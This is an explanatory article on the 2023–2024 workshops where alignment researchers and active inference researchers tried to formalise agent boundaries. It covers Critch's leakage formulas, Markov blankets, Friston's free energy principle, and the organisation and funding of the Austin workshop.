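# The 2023–2024 workshops on agent boundaries and membranes, where alignment theorists met active inference researchers

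## What a formal boundary around an agent is

The boundaries workshops were a few small meetings in 2023 and 2024 where researchers tried to define mathematically what separates an agent from its surroundings. An agent here is a system that is distinct from its surroundings and acts on them to pursue goals, so a bacterium, a person and a nation can all count. Its boundary, or membrane, separates its inside from its environment and limits how each affects the other. The two central meetings were the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop in Austin in February 2024 and the Mathematical Boundaries Workshop in Berkeley that April. Chris Lakin, the main organiser in Austin, suggested in *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety* (2023) that researchers might formalise much of what it means for an agent to be safe as the preservation of its membrane. If that worked, "do not violate boundaries"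 could become a requirement precise enough to check an AI system against. Lakin wanted the participants to leave with promising research directions and empirical projects, and said they might need, for example, a formal language for boundary-based ethics. According to his newsletter *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, the Berkeley workshop aimed to develop the mathematics further, ultimately for use in real-world scenarios.

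Much of the early discussion took place in agent foundations, the part of AI alignment research that seeks mathematical definitions of agency, goals and an agent's place in its world. Textbook decision theory assumes a line between agent and world. The agent receives observations, chooses actions and ranks outcomes by a utility function, and nothing in the world can alter the mechanism that makes the choices. Real agents lack this protection because they are made of the same stuff as everything around them. Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects several attempts to address this problem. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, from 2020, start from a third-person set of all possible worlds and add a first-person perspective with choices and uncertainty. Alignment researcher John Wentworth listed boundaries among the open problems in understanding agents, and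 asked whether they appear by default in complex systems or only under selection pressure.

The other tradition grew out of neuroscience. The free energy principle is Karl Friston's theory that things which persist can be described as if they inferred the causes of what reaches them. Friston's *Life as we know it* (2013) offers a heuristic proof, along with simulations of a primordial soup. It argues that if short-range forces couple a collection of systems, the states of distant systems must be independent of each other given the states of what lies between them. This independence separates an inside from an outside. The inside will then appear to minimise a quantity called free energy, which statisticians also minimise when they fit a model to data, and so it will appear to model its world and act on it. Active inference, the account of perception and action built on this principle, holds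 that perception changes the model to fit the world and action changes the world to fit the model. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) notes that this "free energy" is not a physical free energy. The principle is mathematical and holds wherever its assumptions hold, but whether a given cell or brain satisfies them is a separate question.

### Markov blankets

Both groups of researchers use the Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, coined the term in 1988.

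Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) illustrates the idea with light that shines into a person's eyes, which then send a signal to the brain. Some invented numbers make the example exact. Suppose that a lamp is on half the time, that the eye's signal matches the lamp nine times in ten, and that the brain's response matches the eye's signal nine times in ten. Somebody who sees only the lamp learns something about the brain. With the lamp on, the brain registers light with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.5 for somebody who sees nothing at all. Now let the observer see the eye's signal as well. If the eye signals light, the brain registers light with probability 0.9, and the state of the lamp makes no difference to that figure. The eye's signal is therefore a Markov blanket between lamp and brain. With E for the lamp (the environment), B for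 the eye (the boundary) and V for the brain (the inside), the condition is

p(V, E | B) = p(V | B) × p(E | B)

where p stands for probability and the bar means "given". *The Markov blankets of life* (2018) states the same condition in words: when one variable is known, knowing a second provides no further information about a third.

If a wire ran from the lamp's switch straight into the brain, the brain's response would depend on the lamp even when the eye's signal was already known, and the equation would fail. This is a boundary violation, which means that something influences the agent across its boundary without passing through the agent's own perception or action.

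The equation has no terms for skin, walls or distance. In a comment on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, David "davidad" Dalrymple, who later became the first leader of the UK research programme Safeguarded AI, wrote that boundaries divide a causal model that abstracts from the physical world, not physical space itself. More than one blanket usually satisfies the equation, because adding variables to a blanket often produces another, so independence alone does not identify the edge of an agent. Some researchers also doubted whether a blanket could follow a moving agent, such as a glider travelling across the grid of a cellular automaton.

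### Critch's definition

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, added the structure that a bare Markov blanket lacks. Andrew Critch, an alignment researcher, wrote the post for the online forum LessWrong, and its definition became the one that the workshops tried to improve. It concerns "living systems", because Critch thought that many of the things with boundaries are not very agent-like. A living system has four properties:

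- (a) It is a part of the world.
- (b) It has a boundary, which approximately separates its interior, the *viscera*, from the rest of the world in the causal sense.
- (c) The boundary divides into active features, which direct influence outward, and passive features, which direct influence inward.
- (d) The boundary and the viscera together carry out a decision-making process that perpetuates all four properties.

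Critch formalizes this by treating the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the future depends on the past only through the present. The entire state of the world at time t splits into four non-overlapping parts: the viscera Vₜ, the active boundary Aₜ, the passive boundary Pₜ and the environment Eₜ. The active boundary consists of the boundary features that the viscera mainly control, which can be read as the system's actions. The environment mainly controls the passive boundary, whose features can be read as perceptions.

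At each time step, the next state of the viscera and active boundary may depend directly only on the current viscera, active boundary and passive boundary. The next state of the passive boundary and environment may depend directly only on the current active boundary, passive boundary and environment. The environment therefore cannot directly influence the viscera or active boundary, and the viscera cannot directly influence the environment or passive boundary. For example, a flash of light has to register at the passive boundary before it can change a thought, and a thought has to lead to an action before it can change the room.

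No real organism is sealed this well, so Critch measures how far each one falls short. Infiltration is the inward leak and exfiltration the outward one:

Infil(φ) := Aggₜ≥₀ Mutᵩ( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ) )

Exfil(φ) := Aggₜ≥₀ Mutᵩ( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | (Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ) )

The sign := means "is defined as". φ is a probability distribution over complete histories of the world, since the size of a leak depends on how the world is likely to unfold. The subscript t marks the present time step and t+1 the next. Mutᵩ is conditional mutual information under φ. It measures, in bits, how much knowing the variable after the semicolon reduces uncertainty about the variables before it, for somebody who already knows everything to the right of the bar. Agg combines the values from all time steps, starting at t = 0, into a single number. Critch allows it to be an average, an average that discounts later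 steps, or a maximum.

Infiltration is the information that observing the environment would add to a prediction of the system's next interior state and next action, for an observer who already knows its present interior and its whole boundary. If infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, the boundary is perfect. Critch calls the general case an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is approximate because some leakage is allowed, and directed because inward and outward influence have separate channels.

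### A worked example

The smallest interesting case has one bit inside and one bit outside, and the active boundary plays no part. The outside bit is a fair coin toss, independent of the system's present state. The next inside bit copies the outside bit with probability q and is otherwise a fresh coin toss.

Before looking outside, an observer is completely uncertain about the next inside bit, and the uncertainty is 1 bit. After looking outside, the observer can guess that the inside bit will match. The guess is right whenever copying occurs, and half the time when it does not, which gives a probability of q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2. The uncertainty that remains is H((1 + q)/2), where H is binary entropy, the uncertainty in bits of an event with probability p:

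H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The inward leak at each step is the difference, 1 − H((1 + q)/2).

| Probability of copying, q | Chance that the bits match | Inward leak in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

The leak is disproportionately small when q is small. An outside force that dictates the inside bit one time in ten produces a leak of less than a hundredth of a bit, so a tolerance set in bits would have to be very low to exclude occasional tampering. The result also depends on the choice of Agg. If the outside takes complete control at one step in a hundred and leaves the system alone at the others, the average leak is 0.01 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. The maximum looks like the better choice for a safety requirement because a single intrusion can kill, but a requirement based on it would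 also react to every trivial one-off leak.

A small change to the example shows that the formula does not count ordinary perception as infiltration. Suppose the outside bit has stayed the same long enough for the passive boundary to register it, so that Pₜ equals Eₜ. Even if the inside bit now copies the outside bit every time, the infiltration is still zero, because an observer who knows the passive boundary already knows the outside bit. The outside can therefore influence the agent, even completely, while the boundary stays intact, provided that the influence arrives through the senses.

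Exfiltration is the reverse of infiltration. It occurs when the environment's next state depends on something in the viscera that no action has expressed. Lakin's examples are mind-reading and the brain waves that spread into the fields around a person. Critch gives each leak a formula and treats the two equally, but Lakin defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket and leaves exfiltration aside as a matter of privacy.

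### Decisions, and crossings that violate nothing

Garrabrant called Critch's post the best thing he had read on LessWrong in a year. He had been treating the separation between inside and outside as symmetric. He already knew this was a mistake, but he saw from the directed arrows how much it mattered. He was less happy with the clean division of the boundary into active and passive halves. Critch proposed using the Shapley value, a game-theoretic method for dividing credit among contributors, to assign each fine-grained feature to one half. Garrabrant replied that some parts of a boundary would still seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. The position of a hand that somebody else is pulling would be an example. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Lakin, Dalrymple credits Critch with the mathematics but calls its single, world-wide discrete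 clock "clearly inadequate".

Property (d), about decisions, gets less attention than the leakage formulas, although it is an important part of the definition. Critch defines a decision rule as a function that takes the present viscera, active boundary and passive boundary and returns probabilities for the next viscera and active boundary. Because the environment is not an input, the rule cannot predict the effects of a leak from it, so a decision rule can describe a system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. Critch then measures how far the rule is from a perfect description, for example by how much more surprised someone would be if they predicted the system from the rule instead of the true probabilities, and combines this error over an interval of time.

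If the total error stays small, the boundary has remained fairly intact, and the system's own choices have not ruined the rule's accuracy at later times. On Critch's account, a system survives as long as its decision rule continues to describe it. Even an animal with poor judgement fits this definition, so long as its next move follows from its own state and its perceptions. The environment has a corresponding "situation rule", which works when exfiltration is small and the surroundings remain hospitable, and Critch suggests that this could define a niche.

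Critch uses decision rules to distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. For example, two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, might open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Bailey's decision rule keeps operating throughout, and Bailey opens up by following that rule, then Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it. The leakage formulas alone cannot make this distinction, because they measure information in bits and have no term for consent. Because of this gap, Dalrymple hoped for a theory of boundary protocols, which are rules for when a crossing is permitted.

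### Why boundaries before preferences

Critch's stated goal, which Lakin quoted in the call for applications, was "to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences". A more familiar plan for making AI safe is to have it learn what people want and then pursue that. Part of the case for starting with boundaries is that an outsider can only infer preferences from behaviour, and many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour. A boundary consists of statistical relationships between variables, so two observers who share no values could in principle measure the same mutual information and agree about how much information is leaking across it.

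Nobody could calculate an actual person's leakage directly, because Critch's four variables together describe the entire world in full detail. Observers would first have to agree on a coarser set of variables. Lakin suggested that an AI system might find the relevant Markov blankets by causal discovery, inferring from data what causes what. A researcher in that field replied roughly "yeah possibly" when Lakin asked whether the method could find agents in the real world.

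Critch also connects boundaries to bargaining. A utility function has no natural zero, because adding a constant to every value, or multiplying every value by a positive number, leaves the preferences it describes unchanged. But the standard solutions to bargaining problems need a reference point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. That fallback means little if the other side can make it worse. In ordinary life something protects it, such as the walls of a home a person can retreat to. Critch therefore expects boundaries to play a special role in bargaining. He also guesses that norms of respect for boundaries tend to emerge wherever living systems form colonies, because concepts like mutual information and causation mean the same thing to all of them. He labels this as speculation and adds that there is probably a theorem here.

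In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) tries to make the idea intuitive by comparing two norms: that you should get my consent before entering my home, and that you should look up each season's fashions and copy them. Most people feel that the second is shallower, and Critch's explanation is that only the first involves a boundary. This is suggestive, but it appeals to intuition about one well-chosen pair. A reviewer of the post found it somewhat plausible, but far from clear, that boundaries matter this much, and remarked that Critch had so far produced little compelling mathematics to support the idea.

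The standard example, a bacterium, comes from Lakin. Satisfying a bacterium's preferences would require knowing them, and it is doubtful that a bacterium has any in the usual sense. Respecting its boundary probably just means not disrupting its membrane. In *Agent membranes and causal distance*, Lakin (2024) describes how the cell controls much of what enters and leaves through ion channels and similar gates. An outsider who doesn't interfere with those gates has respected the bacterium, whatever it may want. Lakin acknowledges that this is a low standard, because an agent with an intact membrane stays safe and keeps control of its own inside, but nothing good has to happen to it.

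Even for a single cell, it can be hard to say what violates the boundary. A commenter on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* pointed out that viruses generally do not force their way through a cell's membrane. The cell lets them in, much as it lets in nutrients, and the commenter could not explain why only the virus commits a violation without referring to preferences. Critch's property (d) suggests a possible reply. A virus makes the cell produce more viruses, after which the cell's old decision rule no longer describes it, while a nutrient helps keep the rule accurate. This test relies on the cell's behaviour, not its preferences. But it depends on which processes count as the cell's own, rather than on the membrane, and that is harder to determine from data.

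### How the definition compares with Friston's

After the second draft, with the post nearly finished, Critch came across a 2022 textbook on active inference by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, which had a diagram almost identical to Critch's own. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) divides the world into internal, active, sensory and external states. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), by Friston and colleagues, uses a bacillus as its illustration and lists four influences that must be missing, the same four that Critch excludes: internal states on external states, external on internal, external on active, and internal on sensory.

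| Critch's term | Friston's term | In a bacillus |
|---|---|---|
| Viscera | Internal states | The inside of the cell |
| Passive boundary | Sensory states | The cell's surface membrane |
| Active boundary | Active states | Filaments of the cell's skeleton, under the membrane |
| Environment | External states | The surroundings |

Friston and Critch use the partition quite differently. Friston assumes a Markov blanket, usually together with a steady state in which the system's overall statistics stop drifting, and derives that internal and active states minimise free energy. Critch assumes only that a boundary holds approximately, quantifies the approximation, and derives nothing about what the system minimises. Critch built the mathematics from scratch with Pearl's causal diagrams, having found Friston's writings "somewhat inscrutable" about what counts as a decision, an inference or an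 action.

Critch considers the assumption of minimisation a crucial mistake for three reasons. Many organisms settle for what is good enough instead of optimising. Organisms can also bargain collectively and so save energy for other goals, which a theory of energy minimisation overlooks. And real organisms probably exist because they tend to perpetuate themselves as decision-makers, not because they minimise surprise.

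These objections vary in strength. The one about saving energy seems to treat free energy as something like the fuel an organism burns, which is not what Friston means by it. The point about organisms that settle for good enough would count against a claim that organisms strive to minimise something, but Friston claims only that they *appear* to, under a certain mathematical description, and a creature with modest aims might still fit it. The last objection is more serious. A theory of what persists can describe how an organism keeps its states within familiar limits, but it does not obviously explain what would be wrong with an outsider keeping them there by force and bypassing the organism's own decisions. Critch concluded that active inference was not quite the right concept for capturing respect for boundaries as a moral precept, and Dalrymple, for one, wanted the subject to provide a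 moral precept in mathematical form.

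## Meetings in 2023 that brought the groups together

Before the two boundaries workshops, researchers from these traditions met at several events. Only one group, in San Francisco, focused on boundaries. At the other meetings, researchers discussed broader questions, either what an agent is or what mathematics and biology could offer AI safety.

### Category theorists and AI safety researchers

The earliest contact was an online summit in May 2021 called "Finding the Right Abstractions", which grew out of exchanges between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Topos Institute. The first does mathematical research on AI safety, and the second works on applied category theory, which uses the mathematics of composition to describe systems and how they connect. David Spivak of Topos organised the summit with Critch and Garrabrant, the year before Critch published the definition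 of a boundary. In *Cultivating Strategies* (2021), Spivak told participants that the Long-Term Future Fund had given $50,000 for it. According to Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021), category theorists had tools for building abstractions, and many AI safety researchers felt that they needed better abstractions for intelligence, agency and optimisation.

Several talks were about what makes something a separate thing. Sophie Libkind distinguished systems that pass outputs to each other as inputs, such as two people in conversation, from systems that share a resource and both alter it, such as two organs that draw on the same blood supply. Libkind conjectured that a "thing" is a system that interacts with other things mostly in the first way, which is close to Critch's later requirement that influence should pass through perception and action. Garrabrant presented finite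 factored sets, which recover much of Pearl's theory of causation without starting from a fixed list of variables. This matters for boundaries because a Markov blanket depends on the choice of variables. Toby St. Clere Smithe spoke about a compositional theory of active inference, so the neuroscience tradition was already represented. Spivak thought the boundary of agency was blurry and wanted to shift attention from individual agents to the process by which living things keep themselves going.

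AI safety researchers and category theorists did not always find it easy to talk to each other. In *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, Hirsh describes many conversations in which an AI safety researcher posed a problem and a category theorist questioned its central concept. When one person spoke of controlling AI, for example, another asked whether a thermostat controls a room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh, a category theorist who attended as the summit's recorder, sympathised with the question but could see why it was frustrating. In most of these conversations, Hirsh did not hear the category theorists go on to offer tools.

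Hirsh suggested a remedy from the history of mathematics. Russell's paradox showed that not every description can define a set, and one traditional response was to lay down rules for building new sets from old ones. Perhaps researchers could treat "control" and "intelligence" the same way, by specifying the structure a system needs before either word applies to it. Critch's definition can be read as an attempt to do this. It allows the thermostat and the room to influence each other, but gives each direction of influence its own channel.

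Topos held a second meeting, "Finding the Right Abstractions for Healthy Systems", in or shortly before February 2023. Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *What made the FRA workshop structure successful?*, report that 24 researchers came, mainly from applied category theory and AI safety. Duncan Sabien, who had facilitated the 2021 summit, moderated and directed the meeting. The group met daily to discuss which directions to pursue. Di Lavore and Román valued category theory for keeping people accountable, since a structure either satisfies a definition or does not, and someone may have to change their position as a result. They added that participants also needed to share their goals to avoid getting lost in details. Their post is about how to run a research retreat and does not list the participants or describe any results, so it is hard to tell whether the meeting closed the gap that Hirsh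 had noticed.

### San Francisco and Sapporo, July 2023

The boundaries group met at a workshop on cryptography, security and AI. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technologies, ran it at the Internet Archive in San Francisco. The institute's page about the group gives no clear date, but *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023), a report by the event's chairs, dates it to 10–11 July 2023. The chairs had invited sixty researchers, engineers and funders. Lakin attended, as did Evan Miyazono of Protocol Labs, who presented a project on controllable AI. *2023 Intelligent Cooperation* (Foresight Institute, 2023) also lists Dalrymple as a participant, but the chairs' later report omits him, so he may not have attended. Neither page lists the boundaries group's members.

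According to Foresight Institute's *Working Group 3*, the group started from individual sovereignty and considered physical, intellectual, psychological, emotional, cellular and cultural boundaries. It wanted definitions that people could understand and machines could follow. One approach was to find boundaries in data by looking for Markov blankets in the correlations between variables. The other was to describe boundaries in terms that help people understand and respect them. The group considered applications in software, video games, computer security and biology.

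A search for Markov blankets needs no agreement about values, but it may find some around objects that nobody needs to protect. It also needs measurable variables, which are easier to find for a cell than for an emotional boundary. A description in human terms can pick out the boundaries that people care about, but it gives a machine nothing to measure. The group suggested reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which developers train a system to produce behaviour that people rate highly. This might teach a machine what people regard as a violation, but the ratings would express people's preferences, and Critch had hoped to find something more fundamental.

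The workshop's participants voted for the most promising proposals, and the three winners were a tool for mapping arguments, a private AI assistant and a study of collusion between AI systems. The boundaries project was not chosen. In a talk on a closely related subject, Keenan Pepper of Salesforce proposed building game-like environments to study embedded agents, whose surroundings can affect their thinking. In some of these games, an agent would succeed by revealing its internal state to an opponent, which in Critch's terms would make the inside of the agent easier to read from outside.

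On 28 July, alignment researchers met people from artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in simulated, robotic or chemical systems, at a workshop at the ALIFE 2023 conference in Sapporo. Rory Greig (2023), who worked at DeepMind, invited people to attend in person or remotely. Greig organised the workshop with Simon McGregor and Chris Buckley of the University of Sussex. Buckley also worked on active inference and, with Cialfi and colleagues, edited *Active Inference*, the papers from a workshop on the subject in Ghent that September.

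The workshop aimed to introduce alignment concepts to artificial life researchers and start discussion between the fields, according to ALIFE 2023's *Workshops* (2023). Its three organisers also ran a companion session for research papers and particularly encouraged submissions from AI safety researchers who might not otherwise have considered the conference. The topics they listed in ALIFE 2023's *Special Sessions* (2023) included how to detect agents and representations of their goals, how to describe an agent that is part of its environment, and how selection pressures shape an agent's properties. They also invited work on autopoiesis, the process by which a living system produces and maintains itself.

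Wentworth spoke at the workshop about why alignment needs answers to questions about agency that biologists and systems theorists also ask. Nora Ammann, who directed PIBBSS, a fellowship programme that studies parallels between natural and artificial intelligence, also attended the conference. Safety was still not a major concern of the field after the one day of discussion. After the conference's last day, Dardaman (2023) wrote in *Controlling creations* that researchers there were trying to give artificial systems agency and autonomy while saying little about how to control them.

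### Defining agency or assuming it

A meeting called "Active Inference meets AI Alignment" took place in Oxford in October 2023. Manuel Baltieri, a researcher on active inference and control theory, spoke there and at a second Oxford meeting that month, "Agent Foundations for Alignment: Clear Thinking for Messy Minds", according to his *List of presentations*. The list leaves out the organisers and other speakers, and it remains unclear who they were. The best evidence of what people discussed at the first meeting is therefore a single set of slides, Baltieri's *The free energy principle and the internal model principle* (2023), dated 4 October.

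Baltieri added autonomy to the usual features of an agent, which are goals and a separation from its environment. One slide sorted examples into overlapping classes such as adaptive, autonomous and cognitive systems. The examples ranged from a rolling ball and a hurricane to an octopus and ChatGPT. Lenia, a family of simulated patterns that move and hold together in a lifelike way, appeared in three places, each time with a question mark.

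Baltieri wanted alignment researchers to distinguish the free energy principle from active inference, since people often treat them as one theory. The principle is meant to establish what counts as a "thing" at all, so anyone working from it has to define agency. Active inference, as Baltieri described it, assumes agency and starts from a standard model in which an agent receives partial information about a hidden state of the world and chooses actions, much as in reinforcement learning. It then gives the agent a different quantity to minimise, called expected free energy. Ideally the principle would justify this choice, but a designer can use active inference without it. Alignment Forum's *Free energy principle* makes a related distinction between active inference as an explanation of agency and as a design for agents that competes with reinforcement learning.

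Whether researchers assume agency or try to define it affects which alignment questions they can ask. Those who assume it can ask whether an agent's goals might diverge from those its designers gave it (Baltieri's answer was "probably"), or how the agent will interact with other agents. Defining agency allows the same questions but also requires explaining how to tell agents from other systems, whether parts that are not agents can combine into one, and how agents develop goals of their own. A theory of boundaries has to define agency, because the standard model, like textbook decision theory, assumes the line between agent and world.

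### What the free energy principle has to assume

Baltieri then listed what the principle required, as it stood in early 2021. In plain terms, there were six assumptions:

1. The system changes over time under fixed laws combined with chance.
2. It has a single steady state, so that over a long period it visits each region of its possible states with a fixed frequency.
3. Its average motion splits, in a particular way, into a part that heads towards more probable states and a part that circulates among equally probable ones.
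4. Its variables divide into internal ones, external ones and a Markov blanket between them.
5. The independence that the blanket provides in the steady state corresponds to a lack of direct influence in the system's motion.
6. The most likely internal state and the most likely external state are linked, so that the inside tracks the outside in some non-trivial way.

If all six hold, Friston's conclusion about the internal states follows. Baltieri stressed that the fourth item is an assumption and does not follow from the others. Somebody also has to choose the internal or external variables before working out the rest of the division, so the principle cannot be used on its own to identify the agent.

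An invented example shows why the fifth assumption is needed. Let V be a variable inside a system and E one outside it, with no blanket between them:

dV/dt = −V + wE + noise

dE/dt = −E − wV + noise

The left-hand sides are rates of change, w is the strength of the direct influence, and the two sources of noise are independent and equally strong. The terms −V and −E pull both variables back towards zero, while the terms with w make them circulate around it. These effects balance so that V and E are statistically independent in the steady state, whatever the value of w. Samples taken at widely spaced moments would form a round cloud of points, which would suggest that inside and outside were unrelated. Continuous observation would show that each directly influences the other. Critch's infiltration formula would detect this influence because it compares one moment with the next.

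The fifth assumption rules out such cases, but Baltieri described it as a conjecture. For the sixth, he pointed to possible problems that Miguel Aguilera and colleagues had identified. Aguilera, a complex systems scientist, had helped to organise the Sapporo conference. The second assumption is also hard to apply to living things, because an animal grows, ages and dies, and the only state it could occupy indefinitely is death. A steady state might still be a good approximation for a healthy adult over a few weeks, but a safety requirement would have to cover the times when the approximation fails, which include the injuries and crises people most want protection from.

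### Starting from control theory

Baltieri proposed a smaller starting point, the internal model principle from control theory. Roughly, the principle is that a controller must contain a model of the relevant parts of its environment to fully achieve its goal. The good regulator theorem from cybernetics is similar and more famous, but Baltieri put "theorem" in quotation marks and said that the internal model principle actually holds, under several assumptions.

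A heating system gives a simple example. Let x be the difference between a room's temperature and the target, u the heating, and d a constant loss of heat through an open window:

dx/dt = −x + u − d

Suppose d is 5 and the controller responds only to the present error, with u = −4x. The room settles where −5x − 5 = 0, so it stays one degree too cold. Now let the controller add a stored number z that rises while the room is too cold and falls while it is too warm, so that u = −4x + z. The room can settle only when z stops changing, which happens when x is zero, and the first equation, with z added, then gives z = 5. The controller has reached its target and now contains a number that matches the heat loss, although it has no sensor at the window. If the loss rose and fell in a regular wave, a single stored number would not be enough, and the controller would need a part that could generate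 the same wave.

Baltieri called the principle a "mini" version of the free energy principle. His earlier talks had already connected the two fields by interpreting a common type of industrial controller as a form of active inference. For alignment, he concluded that AI systems that achieve goals do so by modelling their environment, though he warned his audience not to take this for granted. He also noted that control engineers regularly deal with systems whose inner workings they cannot see. However, the heating example shows how little "model" may mean here. A single number satisfies the principle, and an inspector who found it would learn very little about what a complicated system might do next.

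The principle also doesn't determine where the boundary lies, because it takes the division between controller and environment as given. Baltieri's slide groups the body with the environment as the system that the brain controls, which puts the boundary around the brain, while Friston's bacillus has its blanket at the surface of the cell.

To study which systems could have an internal model, Baltieri suggested viability theory, a rather niche branch of mathematics used in biology, control and economics. It describes systems that must stay within certain limits, and it specifies which states can come next but not their probabilities. For example, an animal's energy might be 0, 1, 2 or 3, where 0 is death. From 3 it can stay at 3 or drop to 2, from 2 it can recover to 3 or drop to 1, and from 1 it can only drop to 0. At level 1 the animal is still alive but cannot avoid death. Levels 2 and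 3 are viable because at least one path from each keeps the animal alive. They are not safe, because a run of bad moves from either still ends in death.

This gives "boundary" another meaning. In the example, the boundary separates states the animal can survive in from states it cannot, and the example does not specify where the animal's body ends.

Baltieri was also working on a way to get from the internal model principle back to Bayesian inference, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. In his version, time moves in steps and a belief is a set of possibilities without probabilities attached, which avoids many of the technicalities behind the six assumptions. He hoped a more abstract version would recover the free energy principle, though not active inference, but he labelled this work in progress.

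In *What's next for the field of agent foundations*, a dialogue from the end of November 2023, mattmacdermott proposed sending junior alignment researchers to work with experienced scientists in fields such as active inference, so that they could look for a connection together. Ammann, another participant, liked the direction but had seen newcomers become absorbed in the puzzles of agency without linking them to the risks from AI. She thought that reaching senior researchers would take workshops, conferences and personal networks, not just open applications.

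## The Conceptual Boundaries Workshop in Austin, February 2024

Thirteen people, including the two organisers, met in Austin, Texas, on 10–12 February 2024 for the first of the two boundaries workshops. Lakin had the idea for the meeting and was its main organiser. He had studied physics at Carnegie Mellon University and run operations for an earlier retreat for alignment researchers, and a private donor was funding his independent research on boundaries. In a proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, Lakin (2023) also mentioned his compilation of work on boundaries, which he wrote when nobody had yet organised the topic.

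Miyazono, the co-organiser, had a doctorate in applied physics and had spent six years at Protocol Labs, leading a team that included Dalrymple. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono*, Miyazono directed projects there, including the proposal for the Open Agency Architecture, the safety plan that Dalrymple later developed into Safeguarded AI. In October 2023 Miyazono started a non-profit, Atlas Computing, to build prototypes and attract other organisations to Dalrymple's programme. Dalrymple did not work for Atlas Computing, which was independent of the programme and had received no money from ARIA, the UK government agency that funds Safeguarded AI.

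Neither organiser came from agent foundations or active inference, but both had close ties to Dalrymple, who hoped to use a definition of boundaries in a safety plan backed by tens of millions of pounds. Workshops on the nature of agency don't usually have someone waiting to use their results.

### The call for applicants

Lakin published the call on 27 November 2023, with a deadline of 22 December, and revised it while applications were open. In the first version, he named six confirmed participants: Dalrymple, Garrabrant, Critch, Tushant Jha (TJ) and the two organisers. He wanted six to ten more. Some would have experience with technical or philosophical ways of separating agents from their environment. Others would be free to carry out whatever the workshop planned, such as doctoral students and postdocs looking for a new project. Lakin explained that the worst outcome would be "a bunch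 of promised follow-ups that result in nothing". He also asked readers where else he could advertise, because he did not want to attract only LessWrong readers.

By the later version, Lakin had eight confirmed participants, having added Allison Duettmann and Alex Zhu, and wanted only four to six more. He no longer asked for people to carry out projects, and asked only about expertise. He also added formal computer security to the first version's three fields of active inference, embedded agency and the biology of gap junctions.

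Critch's definition of boundaries had found its first readers in embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. The Markov blanket, in the form Friston uses, came from active inference. Researchers in both fields start with a system that has evolved or that somebody else has made, and try to work out where its boundary lies.

Computer security researchers can instead design the boundaries they want. Lakin's example was a computer in which a process can read or write a piece of memory only if it holds the right encryption key, and only the processes that need the memory get a key. He connected this to the object-capability model, in which a program cannot use a resource unless it has been given a reference to it. In such a system the designer decides what counts as a violation, and the machine can block it. Nobody can design a human being's boundaries this way,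 so the methods of computer security may help to enforce them only after they have been found by other means.

Gap junctions are harder to fit into the theory. These channels let ions and small molecules pass directly between the interiors of neighbouring cells. If a researcher draws the boundary around a single cell, a neighbour can influence the interior through any open channel without going through the cell's outward-facing sensors. If the boundary surrounds the whole tissue, the same traffic is internal. Lakin listed the biologist Michael Levin's work on cooperation between cells as related reading. A cell biologist could have tested Critch's definition on a case where the number of agents is in doubt.

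### Chefs, cooks and the grant

The organisers planned to turn discussion into projects. Lakin called people who had thought about boundaries for a long time, such as Dalrymple, Critch and Garrabrant, the "chefs". At the workshop the chefs and the organisers would choose research directions and think up empirical projects. They would then assign the projects to "cooks" with the skills and time to carry them out.

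The workshop was fully funded by December 2023, with support from the donor Blake Borgeson, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Foresight Institute, which had hosted the boundaries group in San Francisco the previous summer. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5,000 for the workshop or follow-up projects. Austin Chen of Manifund pledged another $1,000 after watching Lakin lecture at a Foresight gathering in 2023. Chen found the approach novel but "very early stage", and kept the donation small because Lakin was a friend.

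Lakin also wanted a seed fund so that cooks could begin at once, without waiting months for a funder's decision. He thought this could determine whether people changed their research plans or just stopped talking when the workshop ended. He applied for $40,000, enough to pay four cooks $10,000 each for one month, from ACX Grants, a programme in which the blogger Scott Alexander funds projects proposed by his readers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, Alexander initially planned to give away about $320,000 in that round, most of it his own money, so Lakin's request was about an eighth of the total. Lakin answered the application's question about the probability of success by saying that he would return the money if the workshop produced no interesting projects.

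The plan had changed by the time the participants arrived. In December Lakin reported many strong applications from potential cooks, and far more interest than the workshop had room for. On 13 January he wrote that the people he had invited all seemed to have research funding already. He was more interested in funding a second, larger workshop, which Dalrymple had asked him to plan and which would probably cost about $75,000. On 6 February, four days before the Austin meeting, he asked Alexander whether the grant could pay for that workshop if he did not use it for projects. Alexander agreed two days later.

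Lakin's description of his invitees suggests that he had mostly chosen chefs. A researcher with a salary and an established agenda does not need a month's pay to start a project, but is less likely to drop everything for one. The original plan depended on people with free time, but Lakin's account does not indicate that the organisers reserved places for them. Some of the later participants may have agreed to act as cooks, though Lakin did not mention any such agreement.

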